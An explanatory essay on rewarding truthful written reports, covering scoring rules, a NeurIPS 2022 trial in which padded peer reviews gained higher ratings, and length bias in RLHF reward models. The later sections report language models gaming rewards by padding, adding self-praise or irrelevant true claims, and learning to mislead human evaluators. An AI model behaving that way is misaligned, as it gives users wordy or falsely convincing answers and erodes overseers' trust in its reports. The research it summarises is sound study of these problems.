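# Eliciting truthful written reports: why simple rewards favour fluent and wordy text

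## The problem of paying for text that cannot be checked

Information elicitation, a field within economics and computer science, studies how to reward people for telling what they privately know. Its classic results concern forecasts. A meteorologist states the chance of rain, everyone sees the next day whether it rained, and a well-chosen payment formula makes honesty her best policy. Written judgments are harder to reward in this way. Journals rely on peer reviews, shops on customer reviews, employers on cover letters, and AI companies on ratings of what their language models write. In most of these cases nobody has a *ground truth*, a correct answer against which to check the text. Whoever pays for such text, ranks it or trains a model on it has to reward something else, often how the text looks.

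*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) prints two reviews of the same paper that show what can go wrong. The reviewed paper was submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. A human reviewer, who leaned towards rejection, objected that methods for learning symmetric functions already exist (a textbook sets the problem as an exercise) and that the paper had shown only that a neural network can start out with this knowledge and go through training without getting too much worse. The other review, written by GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), calls the work a valuable theoretical contribution, praises the experiments while asking for more of them, and describes the focus on a simple network as both a strength and a weakness.

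The first review is *informative*, meaning that it changes what an editor should believe about the paper. Even cut down to its central objection, it would help her make a decision. The second is *fluent*, meaning that it is grammatical, well organised and professional in tone, but it tells her little that the abstract didn't, and stretching it to two pages would not help. Editors used to be able to recognise careless reviews by their length and bad grammar, but Lu and colleagues observe that this is no longer possible because of LLMs.

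### Why a score based on the text alone draws nothing out

Lu and colleagues describe the situation with a small model that also fits most other written judgments. A writer assessing an item, such as a paper, chooses whether to spend no effort, a little, or a lot. No effort costs her nothing, and a lot costs her more than a little. Effort gives her a *signal*, which is whatever she privately learns about the item. From a close reading she may learn whether the method is sound and the idea new, while from a glance she learns whether the paper is well written, and perhaps nothing else beyond its *synopsis* (a summary available to everybody, such as the abstract). She then submits a *report*, which may or may not convey the signal, and the higher it scores, the more she is paid. She tries to maximize her payment minus the cost of her effort.

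Suppose now that the score depends on the text and on nothing else. Call it S(t) for a text t.

1. A writer who hands in t earns S(t), whatever she has seen. Her signal does not appear in the formula.
2. The text that earns the most is therefore the same for a reviewer who found a fatal error, for one who checked everything and found none, and for one who never opened the paper.
3. All of them hand in that text. An editor who receives it learns nothing about the paper, since it would have arrived in any case.
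4. Reading takes time and adds nothing to the payment, so nobody reads.

A cleverer scoring formula does not help. If it rewards page references and specific criticisms, the writer can get the highest score by making them up.

The argument makes two assumptions that often fail in practice. The first is that all texts take equal effort to write. A reviewer who has found an error can describe it at once, whereas one who has not must invent something. Good prose also used to take effort that careless applicants would not spend (economists call this costly signalling). The second assumption is that writers care only about the reward, but many reviewers prefer to tell the truth. With a flat fee every text earns the same, so even a mild preference for honesty decides what they write. Honest reviews can survive under a text-only score, but the score does nothing to produce them, and it works against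 them once the reward for the best-looking text outweighs the writer's scruples.

### What outside data can draw out

To elicit the writer's signal, the score must depend on both the text t and some outside information y that is correlated with the signal. This might be a later outcome, the verdict of a reader who knows the item, or another writer's report on the same item, as in peer prediction. The payment is then S(t, y). A writer who has found an error expects a different y from one who has not, so a different text can maximise her expected payment.

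*Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) gives a general answer to how much information such payments can extract. It begins with the example of a regulator who asks a drug company what share of patients a new drug helps. The company ran the trials and could falsify the results. The regulator can afford to test the drug on one random patient, and records x = 1 if it works and x = 0 if it does not. One patient is nearly useless for estimating the share, but the regulator can still use the result to pay the company 1 − (μ − x)², where μ is the share the company reports. A company that believes the share is 70 per cent expects to receive 0.79 if it reports 0.7 and only 0.75 if it reports 0.9, so exaggerating lowers its expected payment.

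A formula with this property is a *proper scoring rule*: a payment for a forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecaster states her true belief. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, use the same quadratic formula in a study of students' peer reviews, with the instructor's review as the ground truth. They define a rule S as proper if, for every belief q with mean μ and every other report r,

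E[S(μ, θ)] ≥ E[S(r, θ)],

where θ is the true state and the writer takes the averages over her own belief q. The rule is strictly proper if only the truth reaches the maximum.

The first theorem in Azrieli and colleagues shows that payments can elicit only what the writer believes about the outside data. One company may be certain that the drug helps 70 per cent of patients, while another thinks 50 and 90 per cent equally likely. Both give the single trial a 70 per cent chance of success, so no payment tied to that trial can distinguish them. A payment tied to two trials can, because the first company puts the chance of two successes at 49 per cent and the second at 53. Two trials are therefore enough to elicit the variance of a belief as well as its mean, but no finite number is enough to elicit its median. If the only outside data for a written review are a second reader's vote to accept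 or reject, a payment can elicit at most what the reviewer believes about that vote. It cannot elicit what she knows about the proof on page six unless the vote depends on that proof.

Azrieli and colleagues show that some kinds of noise make data worse for estimation but leave them just as useful for incentives, though the payments may have to vary over a wider range. To set such incentives, an editor needs information correlated with the right answer about a paper, but she doesn't need to know the answer itself.

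Work on text mostly uses the *logarithmic score*, which is also strictly proper. It pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Imagine a batch of papers of which half contain an error, and a careful reader who always ends up 90 per cent sure one way or the other. With logarithms to base 2, which give a result in bits:

- if she reports 90 per cent, she expects 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47;
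- if she overstates her case and reports 99 per cent, she expects −0.68.

Somebody who has not read the papers can do no better than say 50 per cent and collect −1. Reading therefore brings a gain of 0.53 bits on average, and this gain has a name. It is the *mutual information* between the reader's signal and the presence of an error: the average amount by which knowing the one reduces uncertainty about the other. For two variables X and Y the formula is

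I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Two extreme cases fix the scale:

- if two readers check the same papers from this batch and always agree on whether there is an error, their verdicts share one bit;
- if each tosses a coin, the verdicts share none.

A buyer can also use this number to set the payment. If the time a reviewer spends reading a paper is worth 40 dollars to her (an invented figure), the buyer must pay more than about 75 dollars per bit, or she will do better by guessing.

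Mutual information also does not, in theory, reward polish or padding, meaning added words that carry no further information about the item. If a writer reworks her text without going back to the item, the result cannot share more information with an independent text on the same item than the original did. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this property. But in practice somebody has to estimate mutual information from actual prose, and a writer can exploit errors in the estimate to raise her reward.

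### The rewards in common use

Most institutions use simpler *naive rewards*, which depend on how good a text looks, how long it is or how much it resembles other texts.

The crudest payment scheme is a fee per report or per word. An unscrupulous writer paid per report does best by submitting whatever acceptable text takes the least effort, and one paid per word does best by submitting the longest acceptable text.

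A second kind of score rewards resemblance to a reference text. Developers of translation and summarisation software have long used BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and word sequences that two texts share, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words. The argument against text-only scores does not apply here, since the reference text is outside data. But shared vocabulary is a poor guide to shared judgment. Xu and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings on two collections of peer-grading reviews. On one, the rank correlations ran from −0.13 to −0.33, so the reviews that people rated higher tended to resemble the reference slightly less. On the other, they were −0.06, 0.17 and 0.26. Wu and Hartline describe a related fault in the standard way of training language models, which is to predict the next word. This training scores "I don't know" below a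 wrong answer because the phrase is rare in the training text.

Platforms can also ask readers to rate what they read. Ratings from knowledgeable and conscientious readers provide outside data. But rating also takes effort, and Lu and colleagues ask what should motivate a rater to make that effort. An unpaid rater may skim, and if the platform pays her according to how thoughtful her rating sounds, it is again paying for text it cannot check.

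The last kind uses a model to rate the text. An *LLM judge* is a language model used to rate texts or to choose the better of two. A *reward model* is trained on human preferences between answers, and its scores are then used to train a language model. Of all the scores that Xu and colleagues tried on ordinary texts, LLM judges' ratings correlated best with people's, at 0.46 to 0.63 on the peer-grading reviews. But the same four judges gave significantly higher scores to manipulated texts in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. The manipulations included rewording, empty filler sentences and a shift towards more extreme opinions.

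A further test in the same study replaced each text with one that a model had written from weak context, such as the opening of a news story or the question alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, rated the replacements above the originals by 0.28 standard deviations for news summaries, 0.69 for long answers to general questions and 1.18 for medical answers. The news result is the stronger evidence that the judge can prefer less informative text, because a summary written without the full article has certainly lost information. A good model can answer many medical questions properly from the question alone, so part of the medical effect may be real quality.

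Training against such scores carries the same risk. Open-ended writing has no automatic checker like those in mathematics, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) says that models trained without one tend to write fluent text of low quality. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that reward models for creative writing favour long pieces and pieces that end with added self-justification or praise. In a model trained on such a reward, these additions averaged more than a fifth of the mean response length, compared with under 5 per cent with the paper's own method. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), a small model gained reward mainly by writing more, and human annotators found the answers wordy, though the four annotators also co-wrote the paper.

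*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models both with a checker and with a reward model, which allows a closer comparison. On a standard set of open-ended requests, the untrained model wrote 668 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of one), and training with a checker reduced this to about 440. Under the reward model, the average ranged from 400 tokens when the training prompts were all mathematics to 729 when they were all chat. So the reward model made answers longer than the untrained model's only when the training prompts were most open-ended. Padding explains at most part of the improvement. On another benchmark, correcting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of the models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points and did not change the ranking.

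### Raters who know part of the answer

One might hope that a rater with some knowledge of the item would be enough. Take an editor who has read only the abstract. She can confirm the sentences in a review that agree with it. She cannot check a remark about the proof, so she gives it the benefit of the doubt and awards it some average credit. Each further remark of that kind then raises the expected score, unless she happens to know that it is false or beside the point. She could refuse credit for everything she cannot confirm. But a real discovery is by its nature a sentence that goes beyond what she knows, and the strict policy would leave it unpaid along with the filler. (A trial at NeurIPS 2022, another machine-learning conference, put padded reviews before raters to see what they would do.)

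Automatic checkers with partial knowledge leave the same gap. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward that checks whether the claims in an answer are true and gives much less weight to whether they are relevant. The easiest way for a writer to raise such a reward is to add more true claims. In biographies, the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and about two fifths of the long answers from each method that wrote at length contained such claims.

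Checklists have a similar weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as it was trained against lists of desirable features. Longer responses satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but length made essentially no difference for items that required something to be absent. The paper presents this only as a correlation, but it is plausible that length itself helps, because a longer response has more room to include the required features.

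### Where the effort goes

The economic theory behind these observations predates language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers whose job has several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get drilling in basic skills at the expense of curiosity and clear writing. On this account, incentive pay makes people work harder and also directs their attention towards whatever raises measured performance with the least effort.

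To illustrate this, the table lists a reviewer's options, with invented figures for a rater who has read the abstract and scores reviews out of ten.

| What the reviewer can do | Minutes spent | Points gained | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add stock suggestions (more datasets, more comparisons) | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Polish the prose | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Restate the abstract at length | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |
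| Read closely and check the proof | 90 | 2 | 0.02 |

Suppose the reviewer values her time at 0.05 points a minute. She does the first three tasks, collects seven points in half an hour, and stops. Checking the proof would be worth her time only if it earned her more than 4.5 points. If only one paper in three has an error, and she earns points only for finding one, the reward would have to exceed 13.5 points, but the scale ends at ten.

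Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task in two ways, by rewarding it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. If nobody can measure the important task, only the second way is available. They show in their first proposition that if the job is worth nothing when the worker neglects the unmeasured part, the best contract (among those that pay in proportion to measured output) is a fixed wage, even for a worker who does not mind risk. For reviews, this means paying a flat fee, with nothing extra for length or polish.

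The result also assumes that people will do some work without any incentive. This seems fair for academics reviewing in their own field, but doubtful for somebody who writes product reviews for a living. It does not hold at all for a language model in training, because a constant reward doesn't favour any output over another.

The same paper offers a reason why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. In the model, independent contractors own the assets they build, which gives them a reason to maintain quality even when they are paid for volume. A freelancer's obvious asset is her reputation, which padded articles would damage, whereas an anonymous reviewer has no public reputation at stake in the review.

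## Padded peer reviews at NeurIPS 2022

Conferences and journals try to motivate anonymous reviewers by rating their reviews. NeurIPS names its "Top Reviewers", and such honours generally depend on ratings by editors or by *meta-reviewers*, senior academics who each oversee the reviewing of several papers. Among 30 research funders in a European Science Foundation survey, more than 60 per cent routinely rated the quality of every review, and some funders discard reviews they rate poorly. These schemes make sense only if the ratings reflect the quality of the reviews. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022. Some volunteers rated ordinary reviews, and others rated the same reviews with several hundred empty words added.

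### How the trial worked

The researchers chose ten submitted papers so that as many volunteers as possible worked on related subjects. They lengthened one randomly chosen review of each paper by hand, taking care not to improve it. They turned the heading of each text box into an opening sentence, repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as prose, and copied in the paper's abstract. The original reviews averaged 268 words and the padded ones 755.

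In an earlier version of the paper, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) print two of the ten reviews in both forms. One is a review of a paper on a method for training models to withstand changes in their data. The reviewer had summarised that paper in three sentences and listed two strengths and three weaknesses, one of which was that the experiments compared the method only with closely related ones. In the padded review, this criticism opens with "The third and final con that I will point out pertains to the experiments". The padded review also copies the paper's abstract almost word for word after the summary, inserting "the paper claims" in places, and closes with a paragraph that repeats the whole review. In the other padded review, the copied abstract keeps the paper's first-person wording, "our approach".

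None of the added sentences gives a new judgement of the paper, and the evaluators had access to it, including the abstract. A few of the sentences are signposts, which may make a review slightly easier to follow.

Of the 458 evaluators, 334 had been reviewers and 124 had been meta-reviewers for other papers at the conference. None had seen the original reviews beforehand. Each was randomly assigned either the original or the padded version of one review. They knew the study was about how people rate reviews, but the researchers did not tell them it concerned length. They gave the review an overall score from 1 ("very low") to 7 ("exceptional"), where 4 meant an acceptable review in which nothing stands out. They also rated from −2 to 2 how far they agreed that the review showed understanding of the paper, covered everything required, supported its claims and gave constructive feedback.

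### What about 490 empty words bought

The original reviews scored 3.73 on average and the padded ones 4.29. Padding also raised the score on every criterion, and all the differences stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing several criteria at once.

| Rating | Scale | Gain from padding | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1 to 7 | +0.56 | 0.64 |
| Coverage | −2 to 2 | +0.83 | 0.71 |
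| Constructiveness | −2 to 2 | +0.37 | 0.60 |
| Substantiation | −2 to 2 | +0.31 | 0.59 |
| Understanding | −2 to 2 | +0.25 | 0.57 |

The last column gives the trial's test statistic, τ (tau), which is the probability that a randomly chosen rating of a padded review is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the original, with ties split evenly. To calculate it, the researchers paired every rating of a padded review with every rating of its original. A pair counts 1 if the padded version scored higher, ½ if the two scores are equal and 0 otherwise, and τ is the average over all pairs:

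τ = Σₚ Σ [ I(x_long > x_short) + ½ I(x_long = x_short) ] / Σₚ |Lₚ| |Sₚ|.

Here Lₚ and Sₚ are the sets of ratings for the padded and the original review of paper p, and the inner sum runs over all pairs from the two sets. I equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Suppose three people gave a padded review 3, 4 and 5, and three others gave the original 3, 4 and 4. The nine pairs add up to 5.5, so τ is 5.5/9, or about 0.61. In the trial, each version of each review had about 23 ratings, which makes more than 500 pairs per paper.

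If padding made no difference, τ would be 0.5. To test whether chance could explain a value of 0.64, the researchers shuffled the labels "long" and "short" among each review's evaluators 20,000 times and recalculated τ each time. The probability of a result this extreme was below one in 10,000. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.60 to 0.69, comes from resampling the evaluators of the same ten reviews, so it does not show how much the effect varies between reviews.

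The form may partly explain the large gain in coverage. Goldberg and colleagues told evaluators to check that a review commented on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. The original reviewers had scored these in the multiple-choice boxes, and the padded versions repeated the scores in sentences. An evaluator who followed the instructions literally had some reason to give credit for the repetition. The gain in substantiation is harder to defend, because the padding added no evidence.

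The padding averaged 487 words and bought 0.56 points, or a little over 0.11 points per hundred words. This may sound small on a seven-point scale, but reviews do not differ very much in rated quality. In a larger exercise at the same conference, Goldberg and colleagues collected 24,638 ratings and modelled each of them as a sum of three parts:

rating = quality of the review + leniency of the evaluator + a remainder specific to that rating.

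They estimated the variance of quality at 0.581, which gives a standard deviation of 0.76 points. The gain from padding is therefore almost three quarters of a standard deviation. If quality is normally distributed, as the model assumes, an average review that gained this much would rank above about 77 per cent of the others. If anything, this comparison makes the ratings look better than they are, because "quality" in this model means whatever evaluators agree on, including any shared liking for length.

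Meta-reviewers raised their scores by 0.39 points and ordinary reviewers by 0.58. The difference could easily be chance, because with only 124 meta-reviewers the confidence intervals overlap widely, so it doesn't show that experience helps.

The evaluators were unpaid volunteers, and nothing depended on their ratings. They might have read more carefully if they had been deciding who received an award. But a reviewer who wanted the award could pad more skilfully than by copying an abstract. The evaluators had also not reviewed the papers themselves, and someone who had might have recognised the filler sooner, so the trial is a weaker guide to ratings by fellow reviewers. It may be a fair guide to ratings by meta-reviewers, since NeurIPS 2022 had 9,634 submissions and 824 meta-reviewers, or about twelve papers each, and few people can know twelve papers well. Each evaluator saw only one version,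 and someone who compared the two might well have preferred the short one.

### Ratings by authors and disagreement between evaluators

The larger exercise involved 7,740 people and 9,870 unaltered reviews. The evaluators included 3,429 authors, who rated the reviews of their own papers. Authors have read their papers more closely than anyone else, which helps them judge whether a reviewer understood the work, but wanting their papers accepted may bias their ratings.

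To separate these influences, Goldberg and colleagues looked for pairs of reviews in which the same author had rated one review recommending that her paper be accepted and another recommending that it be rejected. They kept a pair only if the longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter, and if people other than the authors had given the two reviews average scores within one point of each other. In the remaining 418 pairs, authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average, two and a half times the effect of the padding, and τ was 0.82.

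An author may sometimes be right to mark down a review that recommends rejection, because she can spot mistakes that outsiders miss. But the outsiders' ratings cannot explain the whole gap. Even if they had scored the favourable review a full point higher in every pair, 0.41 points of the gap would remain. The other groups of evaluators showed no strong tendency to prefer favourable reviews.

The evaluators also often disagreed with each other. When two people rated the same two reviews, they gave the higher score to different reviews in 28 to 32 per cent of comparisons, leaving out ties. Random scoring would produce 50 per cent. If all evaluators are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently, a disagreement rate of 30 per cent means that each picks the better review about 82 per cent of the time. Reviewers of papers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed at a similar rate, in 25 to 30 per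 cent of comparisons.

In the model of ratings, only about a third of the variance in a single rating by a non-author evaluator reflects the review itself. The rest reflects how lenient the evaluator is and how she judged that particular review. Raising the share to 80 per cent would take about eight evaluators per review. Editors also differ in leniency. In *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation*, a pilot study in which two editors each rated 90 reviews, the editors' relative ratings were highly consistent, but their agreement on the actual scores was only low or moderate. It is therefore safer for a journal to compare reviews rated by the same editor than reviews rated by different editors.

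More evaluators would reduce the noise but not remove a bias they share. If all eight like long reviews, long reviews will still get higher average scores.

### Evidence that ratings and length can follow quality

Ratings of reviews have some value, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine. Callaham and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability of Editors' Subjective Quality Ratings of Peer Reviews of Manuscripts*, followed 395 reviewers at one journal for three and a half years while its editors scored each review from 1 to 5. To have a ground truth, they also sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with deliberate flaws, which 124 of them reviewed. Highly rated reviewers found twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones, and the correlation between a reviewer's average rating and the number of flaws she reported was 0.53.

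This connection is real, though it concerns reviewers more than individual reviews. The reviewers in the study had written about ten reviews each on average, and averaging over several ratings removes much of the noise. Only about 20 per cent of the variation in ratings of individual reviews was attributable to the reviewer. The correlation also cannot show what the editors were responding to. A reviewer who finds more flaws has more to write about, so an editor who simply liked long reports would also have tended to favour the better reviewers, as long as nobody was padding.

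A reviewer can find twice as many flaws and still miss most of them. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical essay on peer review, describes an experiment in which researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found at most about three of the nine errors.

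There is also some evidence in favour of length itself. In *On The Peer Review Reports*, Maddi and Miotti (2024) matched 57,482 published papers with the word count of one review each, taken from Publons, a website where academics record their reviewing. Papers with longer reviews had more citations, even allowing for the journal's impact factor, the field, the year, funding, open access and international collaboration. However, the association was significant only for reviews of at least 947 words, about a tenth of the sample. Maddi and Miotti suggest that reviewers who write long reports ask for more improvements, which lead to a better paper.

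Their data cannot establish this, because they cover only accepted papers and reviewers choose what to put on Publons. Long reports may also go to papers that would have attracted citations anyway, as Maddi and Miotti note. Still, the padding at NeurIPS took reviews from 268 words to 755 on average, and both lengths fall within the range where the citation study found no significant benefit from length. Conference reviews and journal reports differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that evaluators reward extra words at lengths well below those where extra words show any sign of helping.

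The two results are also compatible. Length may be a reasonable sign of effort when reviewers write only what they have to say, but it stops being one when they learn that longer reviews are rewarded.

### Awards and penalties in 2025 and 2026

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has since announced that the top 25 per cent of its reviewers for 2026 would receive free registration. If ratings like those at NeurIPS 2022 decided who qualified, padding would improve a reviewer's chances. Given the variances that Goldberg and colleagues estimated, a reviewer with a single rating who gained 0.56 points by padding, while nobody else padded, would raise her chance of a place from 25 to about 40 per cent. Averaging several ratings would raise it further, because averaging reduces noise but not the bonus for length.

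In 2025, a division of the Academy of Management, an association of business scholars, awarded best-reviewer prizes based on scores from the authors whose papers were reviewed, according to the academy's *Reviewing Award* page. A reviewer who wants such a prize has more reason to be lenient than to be thorough. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) also proposes that authors rate reviews, and suggests releasing each review in stages to keep authors from retaliating against a bad verdict. This could reduce the verdict's effect on the rating, but it would not stop authors from preferring longer text.

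Penalties have become harsher too. ICML may reject all the papers of a reviewer who neglects her duties, and its *LLM Policy* for 2026 adds that reviewers may be penalised for low-quality reviews. ACL Rolling Review's *Incentives 2026*, which sets out rules for conferences on language processing, says that "highly irresponsible" reviewers may lose the right to submit to the next round. NeurIPS began a pilot against late and low-quality reviews in 2025. In 2026, its *Refining the Review Cycle* extended the approach to area chairs (meta-reviewers), who now risk having their own papers rejected or being banned in future.

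In March 2026, ICML imposed the largest known penalty, which did not depend on ratings. It rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, because their authors had broken the rules by using language models in their reviews (Library Learning Space, 2026). The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers they sent out, so that a model asked to write the review would leave telltale signs in it. Padding a review does not help a reviewer pass this check, because it relies on outside evidence about how she worked.

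It is unclear whether any of these conferences corrects its ratings for length. According to a forum user called root, who summarised a 2025 email from NeurIPS to its area chairs, the conference could reject a reviewer's own submissions if her reviews were flagged as poor, for example because they were too short. Penalising short reviews may well stop the laziest reviewers from submitting two lines, but it also gives everyone else a reason to add words.

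A conference could instead deduct points for length. At the rate measured in the trial, the deduction would cancel the 0.56 points that padding added, but it would also take 0.84 points more from a thorough thousand-word review than from a 268-word one. That is fair if evaluators give points for length on top of those they give for content. If they use length as a substitute for content they have not checked, the thorough reviewer loses credit she has earned. A word limit would be simpler, but if Maddi and Miotti are right about long reports, a strict one could cut short some of the most useful reviews.

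## Answer length in reward models and on chatbot leaderboards

People's ratings of language models' answers have practical consequences, unlike the scores that evaluators gave to padded reviews at NeurIPS 2022. AI companies turn such ratings into a reward and train their models to maximise it, and public leaderboards use the same kind of rating to rank models. If raters like long answers a little too much, models learn to write longer answers and rank higher as a result.

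### From preferences to a reward

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It starts with a model that has already learned to answer questions by training on examples of good answers, and it has three steps.

1. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developers fit a reward model to these choices. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, R(x, y).
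3. They train the language model to write answers for which this number is high.

To get from choices to numbers, most developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)].

Each answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance. An answer that is one point ahead has a 73 per cent chance, and one that is two points ahead has an 88 per cent chance. The developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

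The formula doesn't take into account why raters prefer an answer. If they choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and the reward model learns nothing else from them, it will score the longer answer 0.4 points higher. This is a weak preference in a single comparison, and a sensible one if longer answers are slightly better on average. But training pushes the language model towards a higher reward on every prompt, and adding words raises the reward on all of them.

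A penalty limits how far the model can go. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained their models to maximise

R(x, y) − λ D(new model ‖ starting model).

Here D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets the size of the penalty for moving. If λ is high, the trained model behaves mostly like the starting model and writes answers of similar length.

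### How much of the gain came from length

The 2023 experiments used Llama-7B, a very small model by today's standards, and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, with the more upvoted answer labelled as better. For RLCD, a language model wrote good and bad answers when instructed to, so no human had to choose between them.

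Training raised the reward in all three cases and also lengthened the answers. To separate the two effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. They averaged these gains, giving more weight to groups with more answers, and called the result the non-length reward gain. If training had only made the answers longer, a 110-token answer would have received the same reward before and after training, and this gain would have been zero.

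| Preference data | Tokens before training | Tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins over starting model, learned reward | Wins over starting model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

By this measure, length explained 98 per cent of the gain on WebGPT. That figure is somewhat unreliable because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones, which left little to compare. A second run with three times the penalty kept the lengths closer together, and length explained about 85 per cent of its gain. On Stack, length explained less than half. Those answers were already close to the length limit, and technical questions may also offer less to gain from length.

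The last column of the table comes from an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues threw the reward model away. They paid for length alone, with the formula

R(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |,

where L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 156-token answer earns 1 and a 78-token answer earns 0.5, whatever they say. A panel of 12 LLM judges then compared the results with the starting model's answers on 500 prompts for each collection. The formula did about as well as reward models fitted to tens of thousands of preferences.

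Another of the paper's comparisons suggests that the judges were responding to more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens, while answers from the model trained for length averaged only 118. Yet the longest-of-eight answers won just 48 per cent of comparisons with the starting model's ordinary answers, against 56 per cent for the answers trained for length. Training must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive filler would have incurred a high penalty, so the model had to become more descriptive to write more, which would mean that some of the extra length was content.

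Length influenced the reward models much more than it influenced the preferences they were trained on. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference in 55.7 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 59.6 per cent of Stack pairs and 63.1 per cent of RLCD pairs. But when Singhal and colleagues compared length with reward across eight answers to the same prompt, the correlations were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models gave the two answers in most training pairs similar scores. When they were confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs in which the raters had preferred the shorter one.

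Singhal and colleagues tried several remedies, and none worked everywhere. On WebGPT, three of them cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 127 and 139, and the judges still chose the shorter answers in 48 or 49 per cent of comparisons with the long ones, which is not a significant loss. The extra 90 to 100 or so tokens therefore made almost no difference to the judges' preferences, even though the judges may themselves have favoured length. On Stack, the researchers removed pairs from the data until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The model trained on the balanced data wrote only 148 tokens on average, fewer than before any training, and the judges preferred its answers to the standard model's 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, the same balancing produced a reward model that was right in 52.6 per cent of cases, little better than chance. On RLCD, it barely reduced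 the correlation with length.

More recent studies such as *Writing-Zero* and *Where and What to Reward?* report similar but less stark results. *Style Outweighs Substance* raises a related worry about LLM judges. It found no correlation between their preferences and more concrete measures of how well models behave.

Reward models have become much better at predicting what people will choose. Arena, the organisation behind the ranking once called Chatbot Arena, launched its AutoEval scores in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. The scores come from a reward model trained on millions of visitors' votes, which is then used in place of voters to evaluate new models. Arena reports that it predicts human preferences 8 to 10 per cent more accurately than leading LLM judges such as GPT-5, and that its ranking of new models correlates above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. Arena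 discusses changing tastes, ties and long conversations as difficulties in training the model, but not answer length. A reward model that predicts votes this well has presumably also learned any preference voters have for longer answers.

### Why readers trust longer answers

Readers who cannot check an answer seem to judge it partly by its length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people reported how confident they were in answers from models such as GPT-3.5, after reading explanations that differed in length and wording. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. Longer explanations raised it but did not make readers better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so the extra text must have raised their trust in wrong answers too.

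*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap when 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without an explanation. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people had little confidence in their judgments without help. With retrieved passages or a model's explanation, their average confidence even in wrong judgments was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

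These studies measured confidence and did not ask people to choose between a long answer and a short one. Still, a rater who trusts the longer answer more will probably choose it. The reward model then learns from her choice as if she had checked the facts.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined the effects of training models on rewards of this kind. Models trained to answer questions and write programs learned to persuade human evaluators even when they were wrong. To test whether the imperfect reward caused this, the researchers repeated the training with a reward based on ground truth, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test.

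In the second experiment, the models were right more often, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly, and in some cases fell. On the question-answering task, the reward depended only on the final answer, not on the explanation. The explanations were mostly unconvincing, and many evaluators marked themselves as unsure. The researchers conclude that the ordinary reward had taught the models to exploit human weaknesses, and that the accurate one had fewer side effects. The experiment also shows a limit of rewarding correctness alone, because a user who cannot check an answer needs an explanation she can follow, and this reward did not encourage the model to write one.

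### Holding length equal on AlpacaEval

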